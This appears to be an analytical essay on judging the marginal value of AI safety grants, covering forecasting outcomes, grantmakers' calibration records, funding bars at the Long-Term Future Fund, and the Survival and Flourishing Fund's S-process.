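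FutureSearch needed an outcome that suited very different projects. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. Passing citations didn't count. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version of the question for each proposal, leaving out community spaces and awareness campaigns because the question didn't suit them.

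The exercise also advertises FutureSearch's product. The company is confident in the forecasts because its tool has beaten leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. But none of the grant forecasts resolves until the end of 2028, and a tool that predicts events well may not be good at predicting what a grant would change.

For three proposals, FutureSearch also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for forecasts from the same inputs. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the two forecasts without a donation were close (21% and 25%). For GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how a model was trained, FutureSearch's tool gave 11% and Claude Code gave 28%. Claude Code had found that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel. This 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch thinks a full grant of $2.47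 million would add. An error affects the estimated benefit of a grant less if it moves all three forecasts up or down together, but readers can't check whether it does because FutureSearch gives only the no-donation figures from Claude Code.

FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* identifies two outdated funding appeals. Apart Research was still running a year after it had expected its funding to end, so a donation would affect its size, not its survival. Timaeus had merged into the much better-funded Resolution, and its forecast was only three points higher with its old appeal fully funded. FutureSearch should arguably have dropped that appeal before making any forecasts.

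### Gains per dollar

The next table gives FutureSearch's forecasts for AI Safety Camp's 12th edition and the three proposals it described in detail. The last two columns show each gain divided by the money that produces it.

| Proposal | No donation | Part of the request | Full request | Points per $100,000, first part | Points per $100,000, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 16% | 20% at $20,000 | 26% at $50,000 | 20 | 20 |
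| ControlAI | 39% | 54% at $250,000 | 70% at $1m | 6 | 2.1 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 16% at $250,000 | 27% at $2.47m | 2 | 0.5 |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% at $500,000 | 31% at $1.96m | 0.8 | 0.4 |

AI Safety Camp gains four percentage points from the first $20,000 and six from the next $30,000, a rate of 20 points per $100,000 in both cases. These figures show no diminishing returns, so a donor who likes the camp enough to give $20,000 has no reason to stop there. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published figures are whole numbers. The first rate could be anything from 15 to 25 points per $100,000, and the second anything from about 17 to 23. The rate also can't last, since at 20 points per $100,000 another $370,000 would take the probability to 100%. But a constant rate over this range is consistent with the camp's earlier budget, in which the cost per added project rose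 steeply only when the money went to stipends.

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, shows the more usual pattern of diminishing returns. The outcome being forecast is 250 sitting members of the European Parliament or of G7 parliaments outside the US signing its public statements. FutureSearch estimates that it had between 120 and 130 such signatories in July. The first $250,000 would expand existing work in Canada and Germany and add 25 to 45 signatures. Politics and a shortage of local staff would then limit the campaign, so the other $750,000 would add only about as many signatures as the first $250,000.

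Two outside groups adopting a camp's research is a different achievement from 250 parliamentarians signing a statement, and a point of probability is worth more for whichever matters more. The table therefore does not show that the camp uses money six times as well as ControlAI. FutureSearch also warns readers not to treat its table as a ranking.

Even if two outcomes were equally valuable, the gain in probability would depend on the forecaster's threshold. Suppose a grant raises a programme's expected number of entrants from two to three. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance of at least one entrant rises from 86% to 95%, the chance of at least four from 14% to 35%, and the chance of at least six from 1.7% to 8.4%. The same grant therefore adds 9, 21 or 7 percentage points. In FutureSearch's exercise, the Tarbell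 Center for AI Journalism gains only three points, as Timaeus does, but it starts at 78% and has little room to rise.

### Outcomes that suit training

The forecasting question for AI Safety Camp was whether two recognised AI safety organisations or similar bodies would adopt its outputs. FutureSearch concluded that the obstacle was the strict definition of adoption, not whether the camp would run. The definition excludes hiring and cases where a co-author is involved. The forecast therefore wouldn't count a safety organisation offering a participant a job after reading their project, even though the camp exists to produce results like that.

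The forecast should follow the same people at every level of funding, such as the top 60 applicants, and count how many are in full-time safety work 18 months after the programme's scheduled end. If it counted only graduates, the forecast at zero funding would be zero, because a programme that doesn't run has no graduates. The grant would then get credit for every graduate in safety work, including those who would have found a safety job anyway.

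For the hypothetical research course that asked for $40,000 but could fill 20 more places with another $10,000, the forecasts might look like this:

| Grant | Places | Expected number of the 60 in full-time safety work | Cost of each additional entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15 | 12.0 | – |
| $40,000 | 40 | 13.5 | $26,700 |
| $50,000 | 60 | 14.1 | $16,700 |

The forecaster expects 12 of the 60 to be in the field even without the grant. The next 25 places add 1.5 entrants. The last 20 add only 0.6 because those applicants are weaker, but at $500 a place, these places still cost less per entrant. Forecasting the number of entrants avoids the threshold problem and lets a funder compare courses. A range is also useful, because luck alone would typically move the actual number by about three in either direction.

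As in a near-miss comparison, the forecaster should define full-time safety work in advance and have someone else check the results. The definition has to specify whether a six-month grant for independent research counts, and whether a job at an AI company outside its safety team does.

Eighteen months is also too late for a funder who has to decide about a renewal next spring. Outcomes such as the share of participants who finish, or whether a mentor would supervise them again, resolve sooner and give a grantmaker practice at forecasting. Some early outcomes are poor measures of a grant's value, though. The programme might be 95% likely to hire a third organiser by June with the grant and 2% likely without it, but that difference would be almost no help in judging whether the grant is worth making.

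### Grantmakers' track record

The largest public record of grantmakers' forecasts is several years old and comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy let its grantmakers add predictions to the document recommending each grant, for example that the grantee would hire certain staff within nine months. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that by March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false.

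The predictions were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the grantmakers said they would. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence were the exception. They came true slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

Prieto also reported an average Brier score of 0.217. This is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score breaks down roughly as

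$$0.250 - 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217$$

where 0.037 is the reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones (called resolution) and 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. A resolution of 0.037 is about what a forecaster would get by sorting events into two equal piles, one of which came true 31% of the time and the other 69%. That is useful but modest, and most of the forecasts had taken only seconds or minutes.

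Grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, and they had not yet scored many that were due. Longer-range forecasts did about as well as short-range ones. Prieto thought this might be because people avoid long-range questions that look hopeless to predict.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Unlikely events happened slightly more often than GiveWell's researchers forecast, and likely events slightly less often. Forecasts in the 10–20% group averaged 17%, for example, but 25% of them came true. The researchers were also too optimistic about their own and their grantees' timelines. For a new training programme, it seems sensible to move extreme probabilities a little towards the middle and add some months to the operator's schedule.

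These results are weaker evidence about marginal impact than they appear, because both sets of forecasts come from grants that the funder went on to make or recommend. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that grant decisions depend on judging both what will happen if the funder makes the grant and what will happen if it doesn't. A grantmaker could predict the results of these grants perfectly and still have no idea what the grantees would have done without the money.

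Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions about grants, but there seem to be no newer figures on their accuracy. GiveWell has begun to compare the results of whole grants with its original expectations. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar transcript, covers four such reviews and says that GiveWell hasn't always done them as well as it should. In one, GiveWell found that New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated, had reached about twice as many children as expected, at about half the cost per child. Since GiveWell's expectations can be this far off even with its research budget, a quick forecast about a new course can be too, in either direction.

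### The funding level that never happens

Suppose a donor gives AI Safety Camp the full $50,000 and two outside groups adopt its work by the end of 2028. The donor can then score FutureSearch's forecast of 26% with the grant, but nobody can score its forecast of 16% without the grant, because the donor did give. If FutureSearch had put the second forecast at 5%, it would have claimed a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 10 and received the same score.

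*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right for every choice that has some chance of happening, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the choices that have none. A funder's estimate of marginal impact needs to be correct in both ways, but ordinary scoring tests only observational correctness.

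The gap can also give forecasters an incentive to mislead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is forecast to be more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert who is paid for improving forecasts thinks A's should be 70% and B's is right. Reporting this honestly earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B and never learn how A would have done. But if the expert raises A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid. A forecaster who knew one course unusually well could push a funder towards it in the same way.

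Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is always the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their simplest solution divides a forecast's ordinary score *s* by *d*, the probability of the choice that was made:

$$d \times \frac{s}{d} = s$$

The forecaster's expected score no longer depends on *d*, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision. If a funder had a 5% chance of refusing a course and did refuse it, the forecast for refusal would count 20 times as much as usual. The smaller the funder makes that chance, the more it may have to pay.

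This assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who also have a stake in the decision, as an operator does. A grantmaker who has spent a month on a proposal may also have a stake. Operators are better placed to supply plans and facts, which someone less involved can turn into probabilities.

### What a funder can still check

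The easiest check is to score the forecast for the level of funding each proposal actually received, including the proposals that were refused. Funded proposals test the forecasts made for full funding, and refused proposals test those made for no funding. If a funder gave the proposals it refused an average 15% chance of succeeding without the grant, but 30% of them succeeded, it has probably been overestimating how much its grants add. It can't be sure, because the proposals it funded were different, and it may have correctly judged their chances without the grant.

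Making some funding decisions at random removes that doubt. Dynomight suggests collecting 100 proposals for expensive trials, funding 5% at random, rewarding the people who forecast the results of those trials correctly, and using the forecasts to choose among the rest. Few AI safety funders would give money to a random proposal, but a funder with ten borderline proposals and enough money for five could draw lots, as a programme can when choosing among borderline applicants.

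Afterwards, the funder compares the gain it forecast with the difference between the winners and the losers. As with comparisons of applicants, this requires a large sample. If about 30% succeed, the margin of error is nine percentage points either way even with 200 winners and 200 losers. That is almost as large as the gain that FutureSearch forecast for AI Safety Camp.

Several funders could reach such numbers by pooling similar grants, as long as they all used the same outcome and date. They could also look for cases where funding was decided by something unrelated to quality. For example, if reviewers endorse more projects than a round can pay for, and the order of applications determines which are funded, the unfunded projects show roughly what the funded ones would have done without the grant. If the reviewers instead funded their favourites, the comparison will overstate the grants'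 effect.

Only a simulation can show the same case both with and without a change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI models' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, and let the altered version play on. In one test they added 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, roughly the game's closest equivalent to a grant, and in another they changed its form of government. On average, each of the nine models forecast the altered games more accurately when it took the change into account.

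These forecasts could still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, by now an older model, had a Brier score of 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on those about the change of government, a worse score than it would have got by saying 50% every time. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and a game with rule-based opponents is very different from a training programme. But a funder considering buying AI forecasts about its grants could reasonably ask the seller for results on this kind of question, since a good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish that a model is accurate on these.

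## Refused proposals, funding bars and the choice between applicants

A forecast of what a grant would add doesn't settle whether to make it, because the same money could go to another applicant. Suppose a fund has $150,000 and five proposals, which it ranks by expected value per dollar:

| Proposal | Cost | Value per $1,000 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | $50,000 | 9 | $50,000 |
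| Part-time course | $60,000 | 7 | $110,000 |
| Student workshop | $40,000 | 5 | $150,000 |
| Second cohort of the course | $30,000 | 4 | $180,000 |
| Conference travel | $20,000 | 2 | $200,000 |

The fund works down the list and runs out of money after the workshop, so its funding bar is 5. The bar depends on both the budget and the applicants. With another $30,000, the fund would pay for the second cohort and the bar would drop to 4. If several better proposals arrived, the bar would rise.

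Additional money is worth as much to a fund as the best proposals it currently refuses. The three grants average about 7.1 units per $1,000, but another $30,000 donated to the fund would produce only 4 units per $1,000.

The bar also determines what a new grant really achieves. Suppose a late applicant asks for $40,000 and would produce 6 units per $1,000. The fund has to drop the workshop to pay for it, so it gains 40 units and not 240. In general, a grant of *G* thousand dollars to a proposal worth *v* per $1,000, when the bar is *λ*, adds

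$$G\,(v - \lambda)$$

A fund that saves money can also stop making grants before its budget runs out, if funding the next proposal would do less good than spending the same money next year.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's lists

Few funds have shown publicly where their funding bar lies. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* did so in August 2023, when the fund was short of money. In the year to March 2023, the fund had received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. It didn't generally save money from one year to the next, so its bar depended on donations.

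One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9.

Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund, wanted to show what donations would buy. He ranked the past six months' applications by score and added up their costs from the top to see how far down the list each budget would reach. He and his colleague Linch Zhang then drew applications at random from each level, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional examples. The table lists the examples closest to training.

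| Money for six months | Threshold | Examples that this level would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD graduate to study how AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1m | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5m | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
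| $7.5m | 2.0 | A year for a PhD graduate to change research area after an earlier training grant led to little ($85,000) |
| $10m | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue safety research, with a budget for training ($40,000) |

The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so it could already afford to support the physics student, but support for the master's graduate depended on new donations.

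None of the examples is an AI safety training programme. Zhang also described a common kind of application near the bar, in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research, take an introductory course or read widely before changing career. The typical applicant showed interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a little under 2.5 but just over 2.0. Paying one person to train alone was therefore close to the least valuable thing this fund would do. A grantmaker considering a small course can ask whether $40,000 would achieve more by paying for 20 places or by supporting one such person for several months.

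Donors also had to allow for a match, since Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that others gave. If the fund's next grants do *m* units of good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise do *u*, a donation of $1 gains

$$3m - 2u$$

This is 3*m* if Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise have achieved nothing, and *m* if it would have done equally well elsewhere. The fund therefore told donors to give to another organisation if they thought an extra dollar there would do more than one to three times as much good as an extra dollar to the fund, depending on their view of Open Philanthropy's spending.

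By November 2023 the fund had a better idea of its income, and it published ten examples of proposals it had narrowly refused for lack of money. It based each example on one to three real applications. The proposals cost between $7,000 and $130,000 and again include stipends for career changers but no training programme. One would have given an experienced software engineer $50,000 for six months of courses, small experiments and preparation for job interviews. Another would have given someone with under three years' work experience $40,000 to meet people in AI governance and apply for jobs.

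According to the fund, proposals just above the bar looked much the same as these. If so, a slightly larger or smaller budget would hardly have changed the quality of the last grant.

The third list, which the Long-Term Future Fund published in November 2024, has nine fictionalised examples costing between $6,000 and $175,000. One example is $50,000 for a year's costs of a talent and community-building project in Southeast Asia, the only AI safety training programme on any of the lists. The project has grown from 20 active participants to more than 250, run ten technical workshops with 85% satisfaction, and kept 45% of its first contacts engaged. In a real application, figures like these would show that people like the project and keep coming back, but a funder couldn't use them to work out how many participants had entered the field because of it.

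The list mixes proposals the fund narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly refused, without labelling them. A commenter asked which were which, and whether a request for 10–25% less would have been funded. A programme that could do the same work for 20% less would offer 25% more value per dollar, which may be enough to get a borderline proposal accepted. The fund had said a year earlier that it often offered less than applicants requested, but that those with other options tended to find a 20% cut unattractive.

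### What the lists can't tell a donor

The fund's scores were precise only near the threshold. Managers were trying to judge how likely a proposal was to clear it, so they spent little time deciding whether an obvious acceptance deserved a 3.5 or a 4. The order of examples well above or below the threshold is therefore unreliable. The scores also weren't estimates of value per dollar, so the difference between a 2.9 and a 2.5 doesn't measure how much better one grant was than the other.

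In its August list, the fund assumes that the same people would apply and that it would work in the same way however much money it had. It admits that this assumption fails at the bottom of the range. With only $100,000, many of its managers would probably quit, and the rest would spend more time referring applicants elsewhere.

The examples also leave out most of what the fund knew about each applicant, which strongly influenced its decisions. Because the examples are fictional, nobody can find out what the applicants did next. All three lists were also appeals for donations, though in August the random draws limited the fund's ability to choose flattering examples.

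The lists describe a bar that no longer exists. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers can spend the remaining balance without lowering their bar much. The successor has a different name partly because the lead thinks the old fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. The old bar surely did too, so a score of 2.5 from the old managers would mean little to the new ones.

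EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new Transformative AI Fund, the first due before the end of 2026. The reports are meant to describe representative grants and the reasons for them. Anonymised descriptions of a few refused proposals would be more useful to donors, since those are the kind of proposals their money would pay for.

### Why funders refuse

A refusal is strong evidence against a project only if the funder investigated the project and thought it too weak. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander reports that his grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. He says many of the rest had great ideas, but he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest, or didn't have enough money. He says others were good but didn't suit the programme's approach.

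Hazell, who saw Coefficient Giving refuse plausible proposals for lack of time, adds that a donor's firm preferences can rule out projects that the grantmakers like. A second funder who knows the cause of a refusal can draw quite different conclusions:

| Cause of refusal | Evidence about the project | Sensible next step for a second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Below the bar after investigation | Unfavourable | Ask for the reasons, and pay only with a lower bar or a specific disagreement |
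| Near the bar, but money ran out | Favourable | Treat it as a strong candidate |
| Poor fit | Little | Investigate it afresh |
| No time to investigate | Almost none | Investigate it, and ask whether the first funder will look again |
| Conflict of interest | Little | Ask the conflicted evaluator for facts, but not for a recommendation |

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, of which 40 are good enough to fund. It has time to investigate half of them, chosen roughly at random, and refuses the rest unread. Of those it investigates, it funds 90% of the good ones and 5% of the others. Of the 78 proposals it refuses after investigation, two (about 3%) are good, compared with 20 of the 100 (20%) it refuses unread.

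A second funder who can't tell these refusals apart will find that 12% of the refused proposals are good. That is low enough that the funder may be tempted to ignore them all, including the 20 good proposals that nobody had read. The first funder could prevent this by adding a line to its refusal letters saying whether anyone had investigated the project.

### A year later

The funder can learn more by checking what became of the projects it refused. On the day of the decision, it would save each applicant's plan, score and reason for refusal. A year later, it would ask whether the project went ahead and, if so, when, at what size and with whose money. It would need to email applicants as well as search the web, because a course that never ran often leaves no trace online. At 15 minutes each, checking 40 projects would take ten hours.

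Imagine that a funder does this for 40 refused training programmes of about the same size:

| Result after a year | Programmes | Share of planned places that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in full with another funder's money | 12 | 100% |
| Ran in full without a grant | 4 | 100% |
| Ran a smaller version | 10 | 50% on average |
| Stopped | 14 | 0% |

Just over half of the planned places were offered anyway. If the funder had paid for all 40 programmes, it would have added the equivalent of 19 full programmes, made up of the 14 that stopped and half of each of the 10 that shrank.

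The 12 programmes that found another funder are cases of crowding out. Grants to them would have freed the other funders' money, and if the next-best use of that money was half as good as these programmes, it would have been worth another six programmes. The 40 grants would then have been worth 25/40, or about 63%, of their apparent value. Grants to the four programmes that ran without any funding would have added no places and saved no other funder's money, although they might have let the organisers pay themselves. A funder couldn't use an operator's fundraising record to distinguish these four from the 14 that stopped, since none of the 18 found a funder.

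The result would still be rough, because with only 40 programmes the true share that find another funder could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. Programmes that a funder accepts are also likely to appeal to other funders, so they may find money elsewhere more often than the ones it refuses. Refusals near the bar are the fairest guide to the next grant. The timing of the money also matters, since most of the five unfunded bed-net campaigns that GiveWell followed up got theirs late.

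Follow-up can also reveal missed opportunities. The serious mistakes are among the 14 programmes that stopped. Nobody will ever see how good those would have been, so the best a funder can do is reread the applications, ask what the organisers are doing now, and see how similar programmes have turned out. A refused course that thrived on someone else's money is embarrassing, and may show that the funder misjudged the organisers. But the refusal may have done no harm, because the course still ran and the funder could spend its own money on something else.

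These checks would be easier if funders shared their records, and some are starting to do so. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders share evaluators, has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. It plans a round every three months and keeps applications open between rounds. If funders keep sharing records this way, anyone with access could look up which proposals one funder refused and another later funded.

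### The S-process

Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both choose between applicants with a method called the S-process. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for simulation, and Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together. At the fund, a round works roughly like this:

1. The fund settles which applications to consider. In recent rounds, an application has been sure of a place only if the fund had already approved a speculation grant for it, which is a faster payment made before the main decisions.
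2. Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for each applicant. This is a curve showing how much good the evaluator thinks the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. It usually starts high and falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless.
3. A simulation gives each evaluator part of the budget. They take turns to assign a small sum to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curves, taking account of what everyone else has assigned so far.
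4. The evaluators meet, argue about the results and redraw their curves, and the simulation runs again.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much of the budget to entrust to each, and can adjust the final amounts.

Write *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ) for the value that evaluator *j* puts on the next dollar to applicant *i*, who already has *x*ᵢ. By the time evaluator *j*'s share runs out, every applicant that *j* is still funding has reached the same value:

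$$u_{ij}(x_i) = \lambda_j$$

So *λ*ⱼ is the evaluator's own funding bar. If one applicant's next dollar were worth more than another's, the evaluator could do better by moving money from the second to the first.

#### Two programmes and $100,000

Suppose a single evaluator has $100,000 for a course and a fellowship. The evaluator thinks the course's first $1,000 would be worth 10 units, falling steadily to zero at $100,000. The fellowship's would be worth 6, falling to zero at $120,000. With *x* and *y* in thousands of dollars, the curves are

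$$u_{\text{course}} = 10 - \frac{x}{10}, \qquad u_{\text{fellowship}} = 6 - \frac{y}{20}$$

The simulation would run as follows:

| Total assigned | To the course | To the fellowship | Value of the next $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 5 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 4 |

The course gets all the money until its next $1,000 would produce no more than the fellowship's first $1,000. After that, the fellowship gets $2 for every $1 that goes to the course, because its marginal returns fall half as fast. The $100,000 produces 620 units, an average of 6.2 per $1,000, but the next $1,000 would produce just under 4.

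Suppose the evaluator hears in a meeting that another donor has promised the course $30,000. The course's next $1,000 is now worth 7 units before the evaluator gives it anything, and the simulation gives $40,000 to the course and $60,000 to the fellowship. The outside donor's $30,000 has left the course only $10,000 better off and the fellowship $20,000 better off. This is a small case of crowding out, but it is a good result, because if the evaluator hadn't heard about the promise, the whole $30,000 would have gone to the course when it needed the money less, and would have added 75 units instead of 105.

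The funder can use the same arithmetic to decide how much money each evaluator should direct. If Tallinn drew the first pair of curves for two evaluators instead of two programmes, one would direct $60,000 of his money and the other $40,000.

#### Where the curves go wrong

Operators can benefit from claiming they could use more money. If the fellowship persuades the evaluator that it could use up to $240,000, and the estimated value of its first $1,000 stays the same, its curve falls more slowly and it gets $48,000 instead of $40,000. An evaluator can guard against this by asking what the extra money would pay for.

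Steadily falling curves also fit some programmes poorly. If a programme can do nothing until it has $40,000 to hire an organiser, its first $1,000 is worthless on its own, so a simulation that assigns $1,000 at a time would never start funding it. The evaluator has to spread the value of the hire over the whole $40,000 and then check that the programme gets all of it. This is one reason the fund asks applicants to state the smallest grant worth considering.

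When a programme has several potential funders, one might also hide its interest and let the others pay. Lightcone Commons discourages this with a rule for splitting the cost. If one funder would bring a course's total funding up to $100,000 and another, with an equal budget, would bring it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 equally and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Each can see what the other proposes to pay before committing.

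The rule removes some of the reason to wait for somebody else, but a funder who understates its enthusiasm still saves money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process to some extent. He thinks it would be obvious if they did, and says the fund shuts out those who try.

### How much the rounds give away

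The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given away more than it expected in each of its recent main rounds, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

| Round | Estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $8m | $10m |
| 2023, first half | $10m | $21m |
| 2023, second half | $9m–$21m | $21.3m |
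| 2024 | $5m–$15m | $19.9m |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.9m |

The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, and the 2024 total leaves out a $4.1 million round for computer hardware. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds.

These totals suggest that the budget isn't fixed in advance. If Tallinn gives more when he sees better proposals, a strong new application can raise the total instead of pushing out a weaker one, and the funding bar depends partly on what else he could do with the money. But the estimates may just have been cautious, or he may have had more money to give than he expected.

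Mowshowitz's account of the 2026 round suggests that the bar was high even so. He would have been happy to see his choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had available. This is better evidence for a donor than the totals, because it concerns the projects that would have received the next dollar.

### Projects with one champion

The fund says its system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. The 2025 results for training programmes illustrate this. Twelve evaluators took part, six in the Main track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund also added an artificial evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves and directed about a tenth of the money.

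| Programme | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

PIBBSS brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety through fellowships, among other work. It received more than three times as much as MATS, but the evaluators didn't necessarily think it was the better programme. The curves measure what the next dollar would do, and MATS already had large grants from elsewhere. A track's evaluators may also have given zero to a programme they liked because they thought others had already given enough.

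AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000 recommendation came from a track with three evaluators. Of that, $110,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations, and the camp used the pledge in its fundraising appeal the following winter. If three other people had been the evaluators, the camp might have received nothing, though others might have funded it once they saw that it was short of money.

Suppose two evaluators have $50,000 each and three programmes to choose from. One is enthusiastic about programme A and thinks B is worthless, while the other thinks the reverse. For the programme they favour, each draws the same curve as for the course above, starting at 10 units per $1,000. Both think programme C would produce a steady 6 units per $1,000.

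If the fund averaged the evaluators' curves, A and B would each start at 5 units per $1,000, and C would get all $100,000. Under the S-process, each evaluator gives $40,000 to their favourite, at which point its next $1,000 is worth only 6 units, and the remaining $10,000 to C. This produces 760 units if both evaluators are right about their favourites and 120 if both are wrong, compared with 600 from funding C alone. The S-process does better on average only if each evaluator is right more than 75% of the time.

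That standard may seem high because the best programmes in this example are less than twice as good as the compromise. If a few programmes are worth ten or 20 times as much as the rest, an evaluator who can spot them can be right much less often. Unusual projects are also the most likely to divide opinion, so a committee that needed general agreement would keep refusing them. Grand Challenges, a programme for research in global health and development, follows similar reasoning in letting a single member of its review panel mark a proposal for funding.

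The main argument against the design is that the keenest evaluator is often the one who has made the largest mistake. Suppose six evaluators are right on average about a programme, but each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The highest estimate will usually be about 2.4 times too high, or about three times too high with 12 evaluators. Discussion should reduce this error if the keenest evaluator listens to the others, and it also helps if evaluators deliberately lower any estimate that is far above the rest.

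The design is also risky when a project might do harm, because one person's enthusiasm can outweigh several people's objections. Lightcone Commons offers no veto. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, at least one evaluator did so for each of two projects, neither a training programme. Both projects still received recommendations, one for $667,000.

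For a small programme, the bigger problem may be finding an evaluator who has time to become enthusiastic about it. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, and Mowshowitz says the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, which leaves about nine minutes for each, including meetings. He has always spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times as many, and still thought the process was breaking down.

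Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own interests, which gives them more time for the rest. But a new course may get nothing because no evaluator chose to read about it. After such a round, an operator should ask whether anyone looked at the application in detail, and tell the next funder the answer.
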